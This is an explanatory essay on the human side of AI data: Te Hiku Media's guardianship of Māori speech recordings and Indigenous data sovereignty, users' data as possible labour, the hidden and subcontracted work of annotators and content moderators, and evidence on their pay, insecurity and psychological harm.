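Te Hiku Media, a broadcaster that belongs to five iwi (tribes) in the far north of New Zealand, has a large archive of recordings, many of them of elders who grew up speaking Māori. Transcribing these by hand would have taken years, so in 2018 it set out to build a speech recogniser. It ran a competition in which people recorded themselves reading phrases aloud on a website. Karen Hao reported in *A new vision of artificial intelligence for the people* (2022) that in ten days about 2,500 people made about 200,000 recordings, or 310 hours of speech.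 The first system trained on these recordings got 86% of words right.

Companies soon took an interest. Lionbridge, an American language-services firm, was reportedly offering $45 for an hour of recorded Māori. At that price, Te Hiku's 310 hours would have earned about $14,000. Te Hiku refused to sell because its leaders, Peter-Lucas Jones and Keoni Mahelona, feared that foreign companies would use the recordings to build products and sell the language back to people whose grandparents had been beaten for speaking it.

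Te Hiku did not release the recordings as open data either. Anyone may use open data, but a company with thousands of chips and engineers can do far more with it than a tribal radio station can. Te Hiku instead wrote a licence based on *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship, which means that it looks after the data without owning it and that any benefit should go to the people the data came from. Outsiders can ask for access, and Te Hiku decides whether their project would help Māori.

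Te Hiku's wish to control its recordings is in some tension with its use of free software from Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, to build its first speech recogniser. But Mozilla chose to give that software away, and Te Hiku claims the same right to decide whether to share its recordings.

A refusal of this kind does not stop scraping. In 2022 OpenAI released Whisper, a speech recogniser trained on 680,000 hours of audio from the web, including 1,381 hours labelled as Māori. The true amount may be smaller, because Whisper's developers found that most of the translation data labelled as Welsh was actually English. Te Hiku's staff objected that nobody had asked Māori, and that a poor recogniser in wide use could spread errors through a language that is still recovering. OpenAI let anyone download Whisper for free, so Māori developers got something back, but they had no say in the decision.

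### Indigenous data sovereignty

Te Hiku's position is based on Indigenous data sovereignty, the right of Indigenous peoples to govern data about their members, lands and cultures. This differs from the individual consent that privacy law relies on. Each of the 2,500 speakers could agree to the use of their own voice, but none could decide for all Māori what happens to the language.

In 2019 the Global Indigenous Data Alliance, an international network of researchers and advocates, set out four principles under the acronym CARE:

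- **Collective benefit:** the data should be used in ways that help the community, for instance to build tools for people learning the language.
- **Authority to control:** the community decides who may use the data and for what.
- **Responsibility:** those who use the data must show how their work supports the community, for example by training its members.
- **Ethics:** the community's rights and wellbeing come first at every stage, including in later uses that nobody foresaw.

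The alliance meant CARE to complement FAIR, an earlier set of principles for making scientific data findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. FAIR makes sharing easier but does not address who benefits from it.

CARE is hard to put into practice. Somebody has to speak for the community, and its members may disagree. Te Hiku answers to five iwi, but speakers of Māori live all over New Zealand and abroad, and some might prefer open data that any start-up could use. A licence also binds only those who accept it. *Hidden humans* (a study based on workshops in New Zealand, discussed below) raises the possibility of placing a *rāhui*, a customary restriction that lets a fishing ground recover, on a harmful platform. Participants doubted that everyone would observe one without supporting legislation.

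Vincent identifies a further tension between open knowledge, which depends on letting anyone copy, and charging for information, which depends on keeping some people out. One attempt at a compromise comes from South Africa. *The Esethu Framework* (2025), by Jenalea Rajab and colleagues, describes a set of recordings of native speakers reading in isiXhosa, which millions of South Africans speak. Its licence favours African users and aims to fund further data collection with fees from outside companies. The plan is sensible, but it depends on companies paying for speech they might find free on the web.

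### Do users work for free?

Ordinary users also supply data, through prompts, corrections and posts. Mühlhoff (2025), in *The Ethics of AI*, describes current AI as designed to harvest everyday communication "as a new form of labour". The study *Hidden humans* (2023) gives reCAPTCHA as its worst example. Website visitors had to type two distorted words to prove they were not bots. The system had the correct answer for only one word, and visitors' answers for the other helped to digitise old books and newspapers. Later versions had people identify traffic lights and house numbers.

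The system's inventors reported in 2008 that users had transcribed more than 440 million words. A typist at 40 words a minute would need about 183,000 hours to type that many, which would cost $1.8 million at $10 an hour. That is very little for each of the millions of people who typed the words.

The New Zealand researchers asked roughly forty people, including lawyers, policymakers and data scientists, whether users who generate training data are working. Some thought that an activity that doesn't feel like work isn't work, and those with a legal background doubted that generating data met the legal definition of work. Others said that it must be work if a company would otherwise have to pay somebody for the same data.

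That last test is helpful, but it doesn't show that anyone is owed money. A shopper who scans her own groceries does what a cashier used to do, and few people think the supermarket should pay her a wage.

The test also gives different results for different contributions. Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe is using a service, and the record is a by-product. Someone who wrote a forum post in 2012 was helping a stranger, not a company. But ChatGPT sometimes shows users two answers and asks them to pick the better one, almost exactly the task Anthropic paid crowdworkers to do. Users can skip the request, so answering it is closer to volunteering than to forced labour, but it is reasonable to call it unpaid work.

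### Data as labour

In *Should We Treat Data as Labor?* (2018), Imanol Arrieta-Ibarra, Jaron Lanier, Glen Weyl and colleagues argue that technology companies treat data as capital, a by-product of users' activity that firms collect. They propose treating it as labour instead and paying users for it, which might encourage users to provide better data and give them an income as machines take over other work.

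Individual users could not negotiate such payments. The model would be no worse if one person withdrew her chats, so a company can truthfully tell each user that her data is worth almost nothing, even though it might have a serious problem if everyone withdrew. The proposal therefore relies on something like trade unions for data, which could bargain for many users and threaten to withhold their data. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* likewise proposes that collective bargaining cover the records of chatbot users.

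Paying people for their data would create its own problems. It would give them a reason to produce junk, and chatbots can now write plausible prompts in bulk. It would also put the most pressure to sell their privacy on people with the least money. *Hidden humans* observes that a family that needs a supermarket loyalty card to afford bread can't worry much about its data. Payment would not have satisfied Te Hiku either, since it turned money down.

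### Is a free service fair payment?

Companies can reply that a free service already compensates users for their data, and that service can be worth a lot to them. Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues offered Americans money to give up Facebook for a month and found in 2019 that the median user wanted about $48. The workshops in New Zealand's Pacific communities also took seriously the benefit of cheap contact with relatives overseas.

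But the amount people demand to leave a network depends partly on whether everyone else stays. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues found in 2023 that American students wanted an average of $59 to leave TikTok for four weeks if their fellow students stayed, yet would have paid $28 to have everyone leave, including themselves. A high asking price is therefore weak evidence that users are getting a good deal. This matters less for chatbots, since a user can switch to another one without losing touch with her friends.

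In *Manifesto for a Power-Aware Ethics of AI*, Mühlhoff grants that people often enjoy and benefit from these services. He argues that the harm appears only when everyone's behaviour is considered together, for example in the power that a few companies gain. If so, no deal with individual users, however generous, can make up for it, and the remedy would have to be political.

The idea that a free service compensates users for their data also fits some users badly. ChatGPT users can switch off training and keep the same service, so they are not really receiving it in exchange for their data. Subscribers who leave training on provide data as well as money. The exchange seems fair enough for someone who uses a free chatbot, understands the setting and leaves it on. A person who answered questions on a forum in 2012 and has never used a chatbot has received no service in exchange for those answers.

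## What makes data work hidden

ChatGPT users are sometimes asked to choose the better of two answers, but few know that other people do this for a living. Mary Gray and Siddharth Suri use the term "ghost work" for undervalued human labour of this kind, usually done on demand in short tasks, that keeps apparently automatic websites and apps running.

The name can mislead. Data workers are visible to their families, their managers and often each other, so it matters whom the work is hidden from. Gray and Suri themselves described crowdworkers who trade tips and warnings about clients on internet forums.

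Williams and Miceli's essay for the Social Science Research Council, *Data Work and its Layers of (In)visibility* (2023), describes three layers of invisibility. The first is unpaid work by users, who may not realise they are doing it. For example, cameras in Amazon's delivery vans detect lapses such as yawning. The recordings also help improve the monitoring software, but the consent forms that drivers sign do not describe the drivers as AI trainers. The second is work by people who pose as machines, which deceives customers. The third is work that companies outsource to vulnerable people in poorer countries, whom the public in rich countries rarely hears about.

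Work can be unknown to the public without wronging anyone. Readers rarely know who proofread a novel, and the proofreader may not mind. Hiding work is wrong when it deceives people who would otherwise have acted differently, such as a shopkeeper who would not have let strangers watch her customers. It is also wrong when it keeps workers from getting what their employer owes them, since a worker without a copy of her contract can't prove what she was promised. Secrecy also lets bad conditions continue, because customers can't object to conditions they have never heard of. Hidden data work is much less objectionable when the worker has good terms and knows whom she works for.

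### Subcontracting

Subcontracting can hide workers even if nobody lies. A developer that buys labels from a supplier may never learn who made them, and the developer's customers may never learn which supplier it used. Silva reports that Amazon, Google and Meta refused in 2025 to disclose which human annotation services they had used to develop their AI models.

Silva therefore had to compile SOMO's list of at least 30 suppliers from public sources, such as media reports, union statements and the companies' own publications. Amazon appeared to use 18 of them, and Google and Microsoft 15 each. The list is probably incomplete, and a company whose suppliers advertise their clients will seem to use more suppliers than one whose suppliers don't. When SOMO asked for comment before publication, Scale AI did not confirm that it works for Amazon.

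Subcontracting also lets companies pass responsibility to each other. When data workers have gone to court, Google and Meta have denied being their employer and pointed to the intermediaries. Amazon checks the cybersecurity of the labelling firms it recommends to its cloud customers and whether their employees sign confidentiality agreements, but Silva found no indication that it checks how the firms treat those employees.

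Developers have some reason to be discreet about suppliers. Google reportedly left Scale AI after Meta bought 49% of the company, because Google feared that Meta would learn about its plans. But Google was worried about what a rival could see inside the supplier, not about the public knowing the supplier's name. Nike began publishing a list of the factories that make its products in 2005, and many other clothing brands have done the same, so a company can evidently name its suppliers and still compete.

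### Confidentiality agreements

Many data workers must sign confidentiality agreements. In *Auditing African Content Moderators' Working Conditions*, Tighanimine, Pidoux and colleagues (2026) describe the agreements of two content moderators, who checked social media posts against a platform's rules for the outsourcing firm Sama. Sama did not give them copies when it hired them. The agreements covered information about employees and anything related to the company's operations. Tighanimine and colleagues take this to include a worker's own hours, tasks and performance targets, which workers need to discuss if they want to form a union. The moderators had to stay silent for five years after the job ended, and Sama could ask a court to order them to stop talking.

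Some confidentiality agreements affect workers' private lives. Miceli and Dinika's *Data Workers' Inquiry* describes a woman whose agreement kept her from telling even her psychotherapist what she did. She spent her days looking at graphic content but could only say "I work for a call centre", and the counselling did not help.

Some confidentiality is reasonable, because moderators read private messages and look at people's photos, and annotators may see products before their release. This justifies protecting the material, but it doesn't justify stopping a worker from saying how long her shifts are or from talking about her work to a therapist, who has a professional duty of confidentiality. A court might refuse to enforce the broadest clauses, but a worker who cannot afford a lawyer is unlikely to risk breaking them.

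### Anonymous platforms

On Amazon Mechanical Turk, clients see each worker as a string of letters and numbers, and can reject work without interacting with the person who did it. Workers often know little about clients either, so researchers created Turkopticon, a website where workers review clients.

Some workers are unknown even to the platform. A reporter for AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* posed as a Spaniard and joined a WhatsApp group that traded accounts for Scale AI's platform Outlier. The organiser, who had a Kenyan phone number, offered "verified" accounts based in the United States, Canada and the Philippines. Another man with a Kenyan number wanted someone in Spain to open an account for him. People who work through such accounts hide on purpose, presumably because the platform offers them less work, or none, under their own names. If the account's official owner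 keeps the money, the worker can hardly complain to the platform.

### Products sold as automatic

Companies sometimes sell human work as AI. Williams and Miceli cite research on workers in Madagascar who watched feeds from supposedly AI-powered security cameras day and night. They also cite an investment firm's finding that 40% of 2,830 European start-ups described as AI companies showed no evidence of using AI. They take this as a sign of how common concealed human labour is, but it is weak evidence, since a start-up without AI may run ordinary software.

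This kind of concealment can be a crime if it deceives investors. In April 2025 US prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate, with defrauding investors. They alleged that he had raised more than $40 million by claiming that AI completed customers' purchases, when workers in the Philippines and elsewhere did so by hand. The charges did not allege that the workers were victims.

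Calling a product automatic is more honest if people only helped to train it than if they still do part of its work. Flock, an American company, sells "AI-powered" cameras that read number plates. 404 Media's *Flock Uses Overseas Gig Workers to Build its Surveillance AI* reports that workers in the Philippines, hired through Upwork, were labelling footage for the company's software, according to documents Flock accidentally exposed. The cameras may well work without those people after training. But the footage shows people and vehicles in the United States, and someone who accepts being recorded by a camera if only software analyses the footage may not accept a stranger reviewing it.

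### Workers who study their own workplaces

Outsiders who want to study data work often have to rely on leaks or on what companies choose to publish. In the Data Workers' Inquiry, which Miceli leads, workers do the research themselves. They decide what to ask, study their workplaces with colleagues, and choose how to present the results, for instance as a report, a podcast or a comic.

Miceli and Dinika count 17 of these researchers, from countries including Kenya, Venezuela, Syria and Germany. The project's website, Data Workers' Inquiry, now lists 19. Mophat Okinyi reported on what happened to Kenyan workers after Remotasks, another Scale AI platform, closed thousands of African accounts in March 2024. Alexis Chávez, in Venezuela, described how Mechanical Turk paid workers in gift cards, which they had to convert into usable money. Fasica Berhane Gebrekidan, a moderator from Tigray in Ethiopia,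 wrote about reviewing images of the war there and recognising people and places from home.

Colleagues can get answers that a visiting academic would not, and they know which questions to ask. But the project has few participants, and its stated aims include helping workers to organise. The participants' reports are good evidence that a practice exists but weak evidence of how common it is.

### Data access requests

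Tighanimine and colleagues used the GDPR to obtain documents that employers had withheld. The regulation lets people demand a copy of the personal data an organisation holds about them, and the organisation normally has a month to respond. Five African data workers sent such requests to their former employers, three to Teleperformance and two to Sama.

Both companies first replied that Kenyan law applied, not the GDPR. The workers insisted that the GDPR applied, since Teleperformance has its headquarters in Paris and Sama has offices in the Netherlands. Both companies then sent some documents, but the process took from November 2024 to March 2025. Teleperformance sent one worker a broken link to a form. It also offered the workers their payslips through a portal, but two no longer had working logins and the third could not download anything.

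In the end, three workers received contracts and a fourth received an appointment letter. The two Sama workers also received their confidentiality agreements, although one copy was initially missing the page with clauses 4 to 11.

Contracts can also hide the work. Teleperformance employed one worker as a "Swahili customer representative". The worker expected to translate text but ended up moderating content. Sama gave one moderator a description of her duties that did not use the words "content moderation" or mention disturbing material. A labour inspector who read only these documents would not know that either worker needed protection from such material.

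Five people are too few to represent the industry, and these five had already criticised their employers in public. The legal argument is also weaker than the results suggest. The GDPR covers data that a company handles in the context of a European office's activities, wherever the people it describes live. It is debatable whether that includes the staff files of a Kenyan subsidiary, even after the companies' partial replies. Workers who want to use the documents in a dispute may also need a lawyer, because their employer could accuse them of breaching the confidentiality agreement.

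### A map of Africa's data labour

Several of the same researchers worked with the African Content Moderators Union to map the industry across Africa. In *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa*, Pidoux, Tighanimine and colleagues (2026) started with outsourcing firms' websites and relied on union members to identify firms that had changed their names or described themselves only as call centres. They found 17 firms, which mainly serve clients in North America and Europe. Ten had active operations in Africa, across 43 of its 55 countries. The figure of 43 is rough because a firm may do no data work in some of the countries where it operates, and the map probably misses other firms, especially outside East and West Africa.

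The union also circulated an anonymous questionnaire, which 81 people completed at least in part. Nearly all had been content moderators, and only 14 still had a job. Of the 66 who gave their location, 62 were in Kenya. Of the 63 who answered a question about problems at work, 52 reported fear of reprisals for speaking up and 42 reported strict confidentiality agreements. These shares may be too high for the whole industry, because people in touch with a union are more likely to have grievances, but the most frightened workers may not have answered.

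### The complaints against Scale AI

Platforms may closely monitor workers whom the public never sees. On 27 October 2026 the privacy group noyb filed five GDPR complaints against Scale AI, two in Austria and one each in France, Italy and the Netherlands. The complaints concern Outlier, where more than 900,000 freelancers write prompts, rank answers and do similar tasks, according to noyb's *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers* (2026).

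Five GDPR complaints against Scale AI allege that up to 19 trackers follow people as they work on its Outlier platform, some recording keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds. Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Files Five Complaints Against Scale AI* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that the Paris research group DiPLab found the recorded data could be turned into a video replaying a whole work session. Workers must also send identity documents and a video of their face to an outside company, and the complaints say these checks recur without explanation. Tracking code from TikTok, LinkedIn and Facebook allegedly ran during the work as well (Rijo, *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers*, 2026). Workers who asked what data Scale AI held about them allegedly got no answer (EconoTimes, *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform*, 2026).

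Scale AI rejected the allegations the next day, saying that it discloses its practices and contributors agree to them. *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that no regulator had found wrongdoing by early November. Scale AI's defence depends on whether the workers' consent was voluntary. Workers who refuse the checks cannot earn money on Outlier, which is a much more serious loss for those who live on that income than for those with other work.

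Some of the monitoring has a plausible purpose. The trade in accounts gives Scale AI a reason to check who is working, and a source told Eastern Eye that the screenshot software is meant to ensure accurate payment. Neither reason explains why an advertising company should receive data about someone's working day. If the allegations are true, Scale AI could stop that tracking without weakening its checks for fraud.

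### Does being seen help?

Exposing hidden labour may not help the workers, though its critics often assume it will. Williams and Miceli write that visibility is "certainly not enough", and they quote Noopur Raval, who questioned the assumption in 2021 by asking for whom the work is invisible and what happens once workers are seen. For the man with the Kenyan number who wanted a Spanish account, being seen by the platform would probably mean losing the account.

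Outside scrutiny can bring improvements, though they may not all last. Fairwork, a research project that rates employers, initially found that Sama met none of its basic standards. Sama then supplied more evidence and made 24 policy changes, and its score for 2023 was 5 out of 10. Tighanimine and colleagues report that the score fell to 3 in the next assessment, in 2024/25.

Workers who speak out take most of the risk. In September 2025, according to media reports that Silva cites, workers at GlobalLogic who were improving Google's Gemini models lost their jobs after raising concerns about pay and conditions. In 2024 Google ended its contract with Appen, a year after American workers on one of Appen's Google projects had won a pay rise with a union's support. Google said it wanted to improve efficiency, and the timing does not prove retaliation. Still, other workers could reasonably conclude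 that keeping quiet is safer.

The African moderators had a similar experience. Pidoux and colleagues write that the industry has blacklisted several of the union's spokespeople, and that at least three lack stable work. Journalists and academics who publish these workers' stories, by contrast, usually keep their jobs. The union has also been unable to register formally, which cuts it off from independent funding.

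Pidoux and colleagues also argue that describing data workers as "invisible" or an "underclass", a word in the subtitle of Gray and Suri's book, can undermine those who want recognition as skilled professionals. The five union members who co-wrote the paper all have university degrees, and their job titles did not mention the knowledge of languages and local politics that moderation requires. Pidoux and colleagues draw on the philosopher Axel Honneth's argument that people's self-esteem depends partly on whether others value their work. An employer could praise its moderators' skills without raising their pay, so the union wants recognition to bring better conditions too.

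Much of what outsiders need to know is about companies rather than individual workers. Silva calls on developers to disclose which data work services they use and under what conditions. A list of suppliers, or a blank copy of a supplier's standard contract, would reveal a good deal without identifying anyone who had complained. Workers could still lose their jobs if a developer responded to bad publicity by dropping the supplier, so disclosure would protect them better if developers also committed to keeping the supplier while it fixed the problem.

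## Pay, job security and psychological harm among data workers

Confidentiality agreements and long supply chains also make data workers' pay hard to measure. Nobody has a full list of data workers from which to draw a random sample, so researchers rely on computer logs, payslips, interviews and surveys of whoever responds.

### From a piece rate to an hourly wage

Many crowdworkers earn a piece rate, a fixed sum per task. Their hourly wage depends on how long each task takes, including the time for which nobody pays them. Suppose a platform offers 5 cents for labelling a picture, and the labelling takes 90 seconds. A worker could label 40 pictures an hour, so the job appears to pay $2.00 an hour. But if she also spends 40 seconds finding each task, every picture takes 130 seconds, and clients may reject a tenth of her work without paying. Her wage is then:

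(3,600 ÷ 130) × $0.05 × 0.9 ≈ $1.25 an hour

The example is invented, but *A Data-Driven Analysis of Workers' Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk* (Hara, Adams and colleagues, 2017) measured the same kinds of loss. The data came from workers who had installed a browser plugin that showed them what tasks paid per hour. The plugin recorded 3.8 million tasks by 2,676 workers between September 2014 and January 2017. The median worker earned about $2 an hour, and only about 4% averaged more than the US federal minimum wage of $7.25.

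These workers lost far more time to abandoned tasks than to rejected ones. They abandoned 12.8% of tasks, and those tasks took nearly a third of their recorded working time. The logs don't show why, though unclear instructions and broken pages are likely reasons. Clients rejected only 0.6% of the tasks whose outcome the plugin recorded, so the 10% in the invented example is much too high for this group. But a low approval rate can shut a worker out of later tasks, and some people probably abandoned tasks to avoid rejection. The workers also lost about 4,600 hours between tasks, counting only gaps of up to a minute and so leaving out longer searches.

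Most clients paid more than the median wage. The average client paid $11.58 an hour and the median client $4.57, but a few clients pulled the median wage down by posting huge numbers of low-paid tasks. One of them posted more than 400,000 of the tasks in the logs.

People who install a wage-tracking plugin may not be typical workers. The median user logged only about six hours of work in total, so the $2 figure partly reflects beginners. Many Mechanical Turk workers live in India, where the American minimum wage is a poor benchmark for local pay. The logs are also about a decade old, so they are better evidence of how piece rates work than of what AI developers pay now.

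### Sama's work for OpenAI

The best-known pay figures in the industry come from Kenya. Starting in November 2021, OpenAI sent Sama tens of thousands of passages to label for ChatGPT's safety filter. Some described child sexual abuse, murder or torture in graphic detail. For the TIME magazine investigation *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, Perrigo (2023) examined payslips and internal documents and interviewed four of the roughly three dozen people on the project.

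Sama's workers took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour after tax. The most junior, who were the majority, earned a basic salary of $170 a month and a bonus of about $70 for handling explicit material. OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour, between six and nine times what the workers took home. Sama replied that the rate also covered offices, benefits and supervisors, and that workers could earn between $1.46 and $3.74 after tax. It declined to say which jobs paid the most.

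Sama and its workers also disagreed about the workload. Three workers said that Sama expected them to label 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, while Sama said 70. A passage could be more than 1,000 words long. Workers would have had two to four minutes for each one by their own account, or nearly eight by Sama's.

Kenya had no universal minimum wage, but the minimum for a receptionist in Nairobi was $1.52 an hour. The lowest-paid labellers took home less than that, though minimum wages normally apply before tax, so their gross pay may have met the minimum.

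The payslips make this case unusually well documented, but it covers about three dozen people for a few months, so it can't show what data workers in Kenya typically earn.

### Pay in the United States

Low pay also occurs in richer countries. The Alphabet Workers Union, which is part of the Communications Workers of America, and the campaign group TechEquity surveyed 160 American data workers between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them. According to their report, *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, the median respondent earned $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 a year.

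Many also waited for work without pay. About two-thirds spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and 26% spent more than eight. Only 30% said their employer paid them for this time. Someone on the median wage who waited eight unpaid hours a week would earn about $11.76 for each hour at the computer. Just over half of respondents also said they did not get paid for taking the tests that qualify them for projects.

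The union recruited respondents through social media and workers' networks, which probably attracted people with complaints. The union also has an interest in showing that conditions are bad. Some of the survey's percentages conflict, with independent contractors making up 23% of the sample in one place and 19% in another. The survey is good evidence that badly paid data work exists in the United States, but it can't show how common such work is.

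### Minimum wages and living wages

| Workers | Hourly pay | Comparison | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical Turk, 2014–2017 | About $2 (median) | US federal minimum: $7.25 | Logs from 2,676 workers (Hara and colleagues) |
| Sama's OpenAI project, 2021–2022 | $1.32 to $2 after tax | Nairobi receptionist's minimum: $1.52 | Payslips and four interviews (Perrigo) |
| US data workers, 2025 | $15 (median) | US federal minimum: $7.25 | Survey of 160 workers (AWU-CWA and TechEquity) |

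The American workers' median pay is twice the federal minimum wage, but many states set a higher minimum. Kirn Gill, who rated search results for Google through the outsourcing firm Telus, earned $14 an hour in Missouri when the state minimum was $13.75. He expected to lose his job when the minimum rose to $15.

A living wage covers a basic but decent life, including housing, food and healthcare, and is usually well above the legal minimum. A calculator run by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology estimates it at roughly $20 an hour or more in most American states, even for a single adult without children. The survey responses also suggest that $15 is not enough. A quarter of respondents relied on public assistance, mainly for food and healthcare, and 22% said they had been homeless at some point because they could not afford housing. But the survey does not show whether they were homeless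 before or after they started data work.

Comparisons of pay between countries need to account for differences in prices. GIZ's *Invisible Workers, Visible Harms* (2026), which the Aapti Institute wrote for Germany's state-owned development agency, compares the $2 an hour that Kenyans earned with about $15 for American contractors who also worked on ChatGPT. Prices in Kenya were then around 40% of American ones, so $2 there bought roughly what $5 would buy in the United States. This makes the gap much smaller, but the Americans could still buy about three times as much with an hour's pay.

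Some widely quoted pay figures are per task, so they can't be compared with an hourly minimum wage. *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025), a report by the news agency AFP published in Dawn, describes a Venezuelan in Colombia who earns between 5 and 25 cents a task on five platforms. Depending on how long the tasks take, this could be a good local wage or almost nothing. The same report puts pay on Scale AI's platform Remotasks at about one cent for tasks that can take several hours. Scale AI told AFP that its hourly rates match or exceed the minimum wage wherever it operates. If the company bases those rates only on the time it expects a task to take, a slower worker could still earn less than the minimum.

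### Fairwork's ratings

Fairwork, the project that rated Sama, gives each company a score out of 10, based on pay, conditions, contracts, management and workers' representation. Each of these five principles is worth up to two points, one for meeting a basic standard and a second for meeting a stricter one. For pay, a company gets the first point if its workers earn at least the local minimum wage after their costs, and the second if they earn a local living wage. Fairwork's researchers study documents and interview workers and managers.

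Fairwork awards a point only if it finds enough evidence that the company meets the standard. A missing point may mean that the company treats its workers badly or that it did not show enough evidence that it meets the standard. The total score can also hide differences that matter to workers. Two companies might both score 5, even though one has clear contracts but poor pay and the other pays decently but gives workers no way to be heard.

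### Work that can stop without warning

A worker's yearly income depends on both the hourly rate and how steady the work is. In the American survey, 31% of respondents said that a company had suspended them, and nearly nine in ten of them received no pay during the suspension. A former worker on Scale AI's platform Outlier lost access for three months after an unexplained notice about breaking the rules. A manager eventually restored the account, and the worker concluded that software had flagged it by mistake.

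Outsourcing firms often hire people on short contracts. GIZ reports that workers in Africa and Asia described contracts of less than six months, and that some employers in Kenya let contracts expire just before workers would qualify for regular benefits. In the Philippines, some firms take away a whole team's days off if one member misses a target. The Aapti Institute's report, which draws on published research and consultations with workers, organisers and other experts, describes these practices in detail but doesn't measure how many employers use them.

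### Lawyers, doctors and writers who train models

AI developers increasingly need people who can judge a contract, a diagnosis or a short story. Outlier has advertised work for biologists and for speakers of Malay at $30 to $50 an hour. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) reports that rates for the most sought-after professionals, such as lawyers, programmers and investment bankers, can be $150 an hour or more.

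In August 2026 Mercor was paying its 30,000 contractors an average of about $133 a day each, less than one hour's pay at $150, so few people can be earning that rate full-time. The average could reflect short hours, modest rates or both. In the American survey, independent contractors earned a median of $20.50 an hour and lacked the minimum wage and overtime protection that employees have.

Projects for professionals can also end suddenly. In November 2025 Mercor reportedly closed a project for Meta that had about 5,000 contractors and invited them to join a similar one at $16 an hour instead of $21. A degree doesn't always lead to specialised work. One worker with a PhD told the union's interviewers that a company had recruited biologists and then given almost all of them the same tasks as everyone else.

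Many workers suspect that they are training their replacements. In the American survey, 52% believed they were training AI to do other people's jobs and 36% believed it would do their own. The survey measured expectations rather than actual job losses, but the worry is reasonable, since developers pay lawyers for corrections so that a model can do more of their work. A lawyer who refuses loses the fee and rarely protects their job, because the developer can hire someone else. The fee is especially hard to give up for someone who has already lost work to a chatbot, as the content marketer Katya had.

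### Evidence of psychological harm

Much of the evidence on trauma concerns content moderators, whose work often includes watching videos of real violence. Annotators who prepare data for AI systems can see similar material. Ephantus Kanyugi, a Kenyan labeller, told AFP that he had to zoom in on the wounds of dead people and outline them. The workers on the OpenAI project mostly read text, which may affect people differently than images or video.

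The most detailed evidence of psychological harm comes from workers' own accounts. All four people whom Perrigo interviewed said the work had scarred them mentally, and one had recurring visions of a passage about sexual abuse. In *'AI Is African Intelligence'* (Koebler, 2026), Michael Geoffrey Asia describes spending eight hours a day annotating pornography and then working a second job posing as a chatbot in sexual conversations. Asia developed insomnia and post-traumatic stress disorder, and could no longer be intimate with his wife. Such accounts can't establish how common this harm is, because reporters look for people who have been harmed, and those people have more reason to talk.

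In a Kenyan court case against Meta and Sama, a psychiatrist examined 144 of the 185 former Facebook moderators who were suing. He diagnosed all 144 with PTSD, severe in most cases, in reports that their lawyers filed in December 2024. By comparison, the World Health Organization estimates that about 4% of people worldwide have PTSD at some point in their lives.

The two figures come from very different groups, since people with symptoms are more likely to sue. The diagnoses also come from examinations done for a lawsuit, and Meta's lawyers can dispute them. But selection probably can't explain the whole difference. About 260 moderators lost their jobs when Sama closed its moderation office in 2023. If the diagnoses are right and all 144 people worked there at the end, more than half of the final workforce had PTSD, even if none of the others did.

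In the United States, Facebook agreed in 2020 to pay $52 million to settle a similar claim brought on behalf of more than 10,000 current and former moderators. It did not admit wrongdoing, and the settlement ended the case before a court decided whether the work had caused their illnesses.

In 2024 Ruth Spence and colleagues published a survey of about 200 moderators that used standard psychological questionnaires. More than a quarter showed moderate to severe distress, and those who saw disturbing material more often tended to be more distressed. This is consistent with the material causing harm, but the survey took place at a single point in time, so it can't establish whether the exposure or the distress came first. The questionnaire scores also don't amount to clinical diagnoses.

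None of this evidence includes a good comparison group. Low pay, night shifts and fear of dismissal can also make people ill, and some moderators in Nairobi had fled wars before they took the job. A better study would follow two groups at the same firm from their first day, one labelling violent material and the other labelling street scenes for the same pay. It would also have to trace people who quit, since the worst affected may leave first. Outside researchers would need an employer's cooperation to run such a study.

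Employers can limit exposure and provide counselling without waiting for that study. Sama said its workers could see licensed therapists individually at any time, but workers on the OpenAI project said the sessions were rare and unhelpful. Scale AI says it warns people about sensitive tasks, lets them stop and offers a support line. In the American survey, 62% of respondents said their employer offered no mental health support. Most could opt out of sensitive material, but 11% said they would lose their jobs if they refused to sign a consent form for it. One Telus worker said opting out might leave no tasks.

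### Why some workers want these jobs

Many data workers want to keep the work but on better terms. Respondents to the American survey liked working from home and choosing their hours. About a third had a disability, and one interviewee had moved to online work after catching COVID three times at a previous job. Others looked after children or had made friends among their colleagues. These answers are fairly persuasive because they come from a union survey designed to document bad conditions.

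Data work also attracts people whom other employers overlook. Claartje ter Hoeven and her team posted a short survey as a paid task on platforms in Europe, and more than 5,000 people completed it. According to WageIndicator's *Ghostwork*, many respondents were highly educated, and data workers are often migrants or people who care for relatives. They may have no realistic chance of other paid work.

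Economists from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran a randomised trial of Sama's training and hiring programme in Nairobi and reported the results in 2021. Applicants who received training and a referral for a job at Sama later earned more and had less unemployment than a control group. The trial is better evidence than testimony is that such a job can help people, but it does not show that reading descriptions of child abuse is harmless to them.

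Sama ended its work for OpenAI in February 2022, eight months early. It said that OpenAI had asked it to collect images in illegal categories, which OpenAI called a miscommunication. Most of the workers moved to projects without the $70 bonus, and some lost their jobs. One worker recalled that when managers said they did not want to expose staff to such material again, the staff replied that the work was "a way to provide for our families". The next section discusses whether an employer wrongs people by offering them such a job.

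### Lawsuits and unions

Kenyan moderators have won the right to sue Meta in Kenya but have not yet won their cases. Daniel Motaung, a former moderator, sued Meta and Sama in 2022 over working conditions and the suppression of a union. A second case, brought by 43 moderators in 2023 and later expanded to 185, alleges that they lost their jobs and were blacklisted for organising. Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no jurisdiction over it because it did not operate in Kenya. The Court of Appeal rejected this argument in September 2024 and allowed both cases to continue, without deciding whether the claims were true.

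The ruling could benefit many workers besides these moderators, since it lets workers pursue the company at the top of the supply chain as well as the outsourcing firm. A bill proposed in Kenya in 2024 would remove much of that benefit because, according to GIZ, it would shield large technology companies from liability for how their contractors treat workers.

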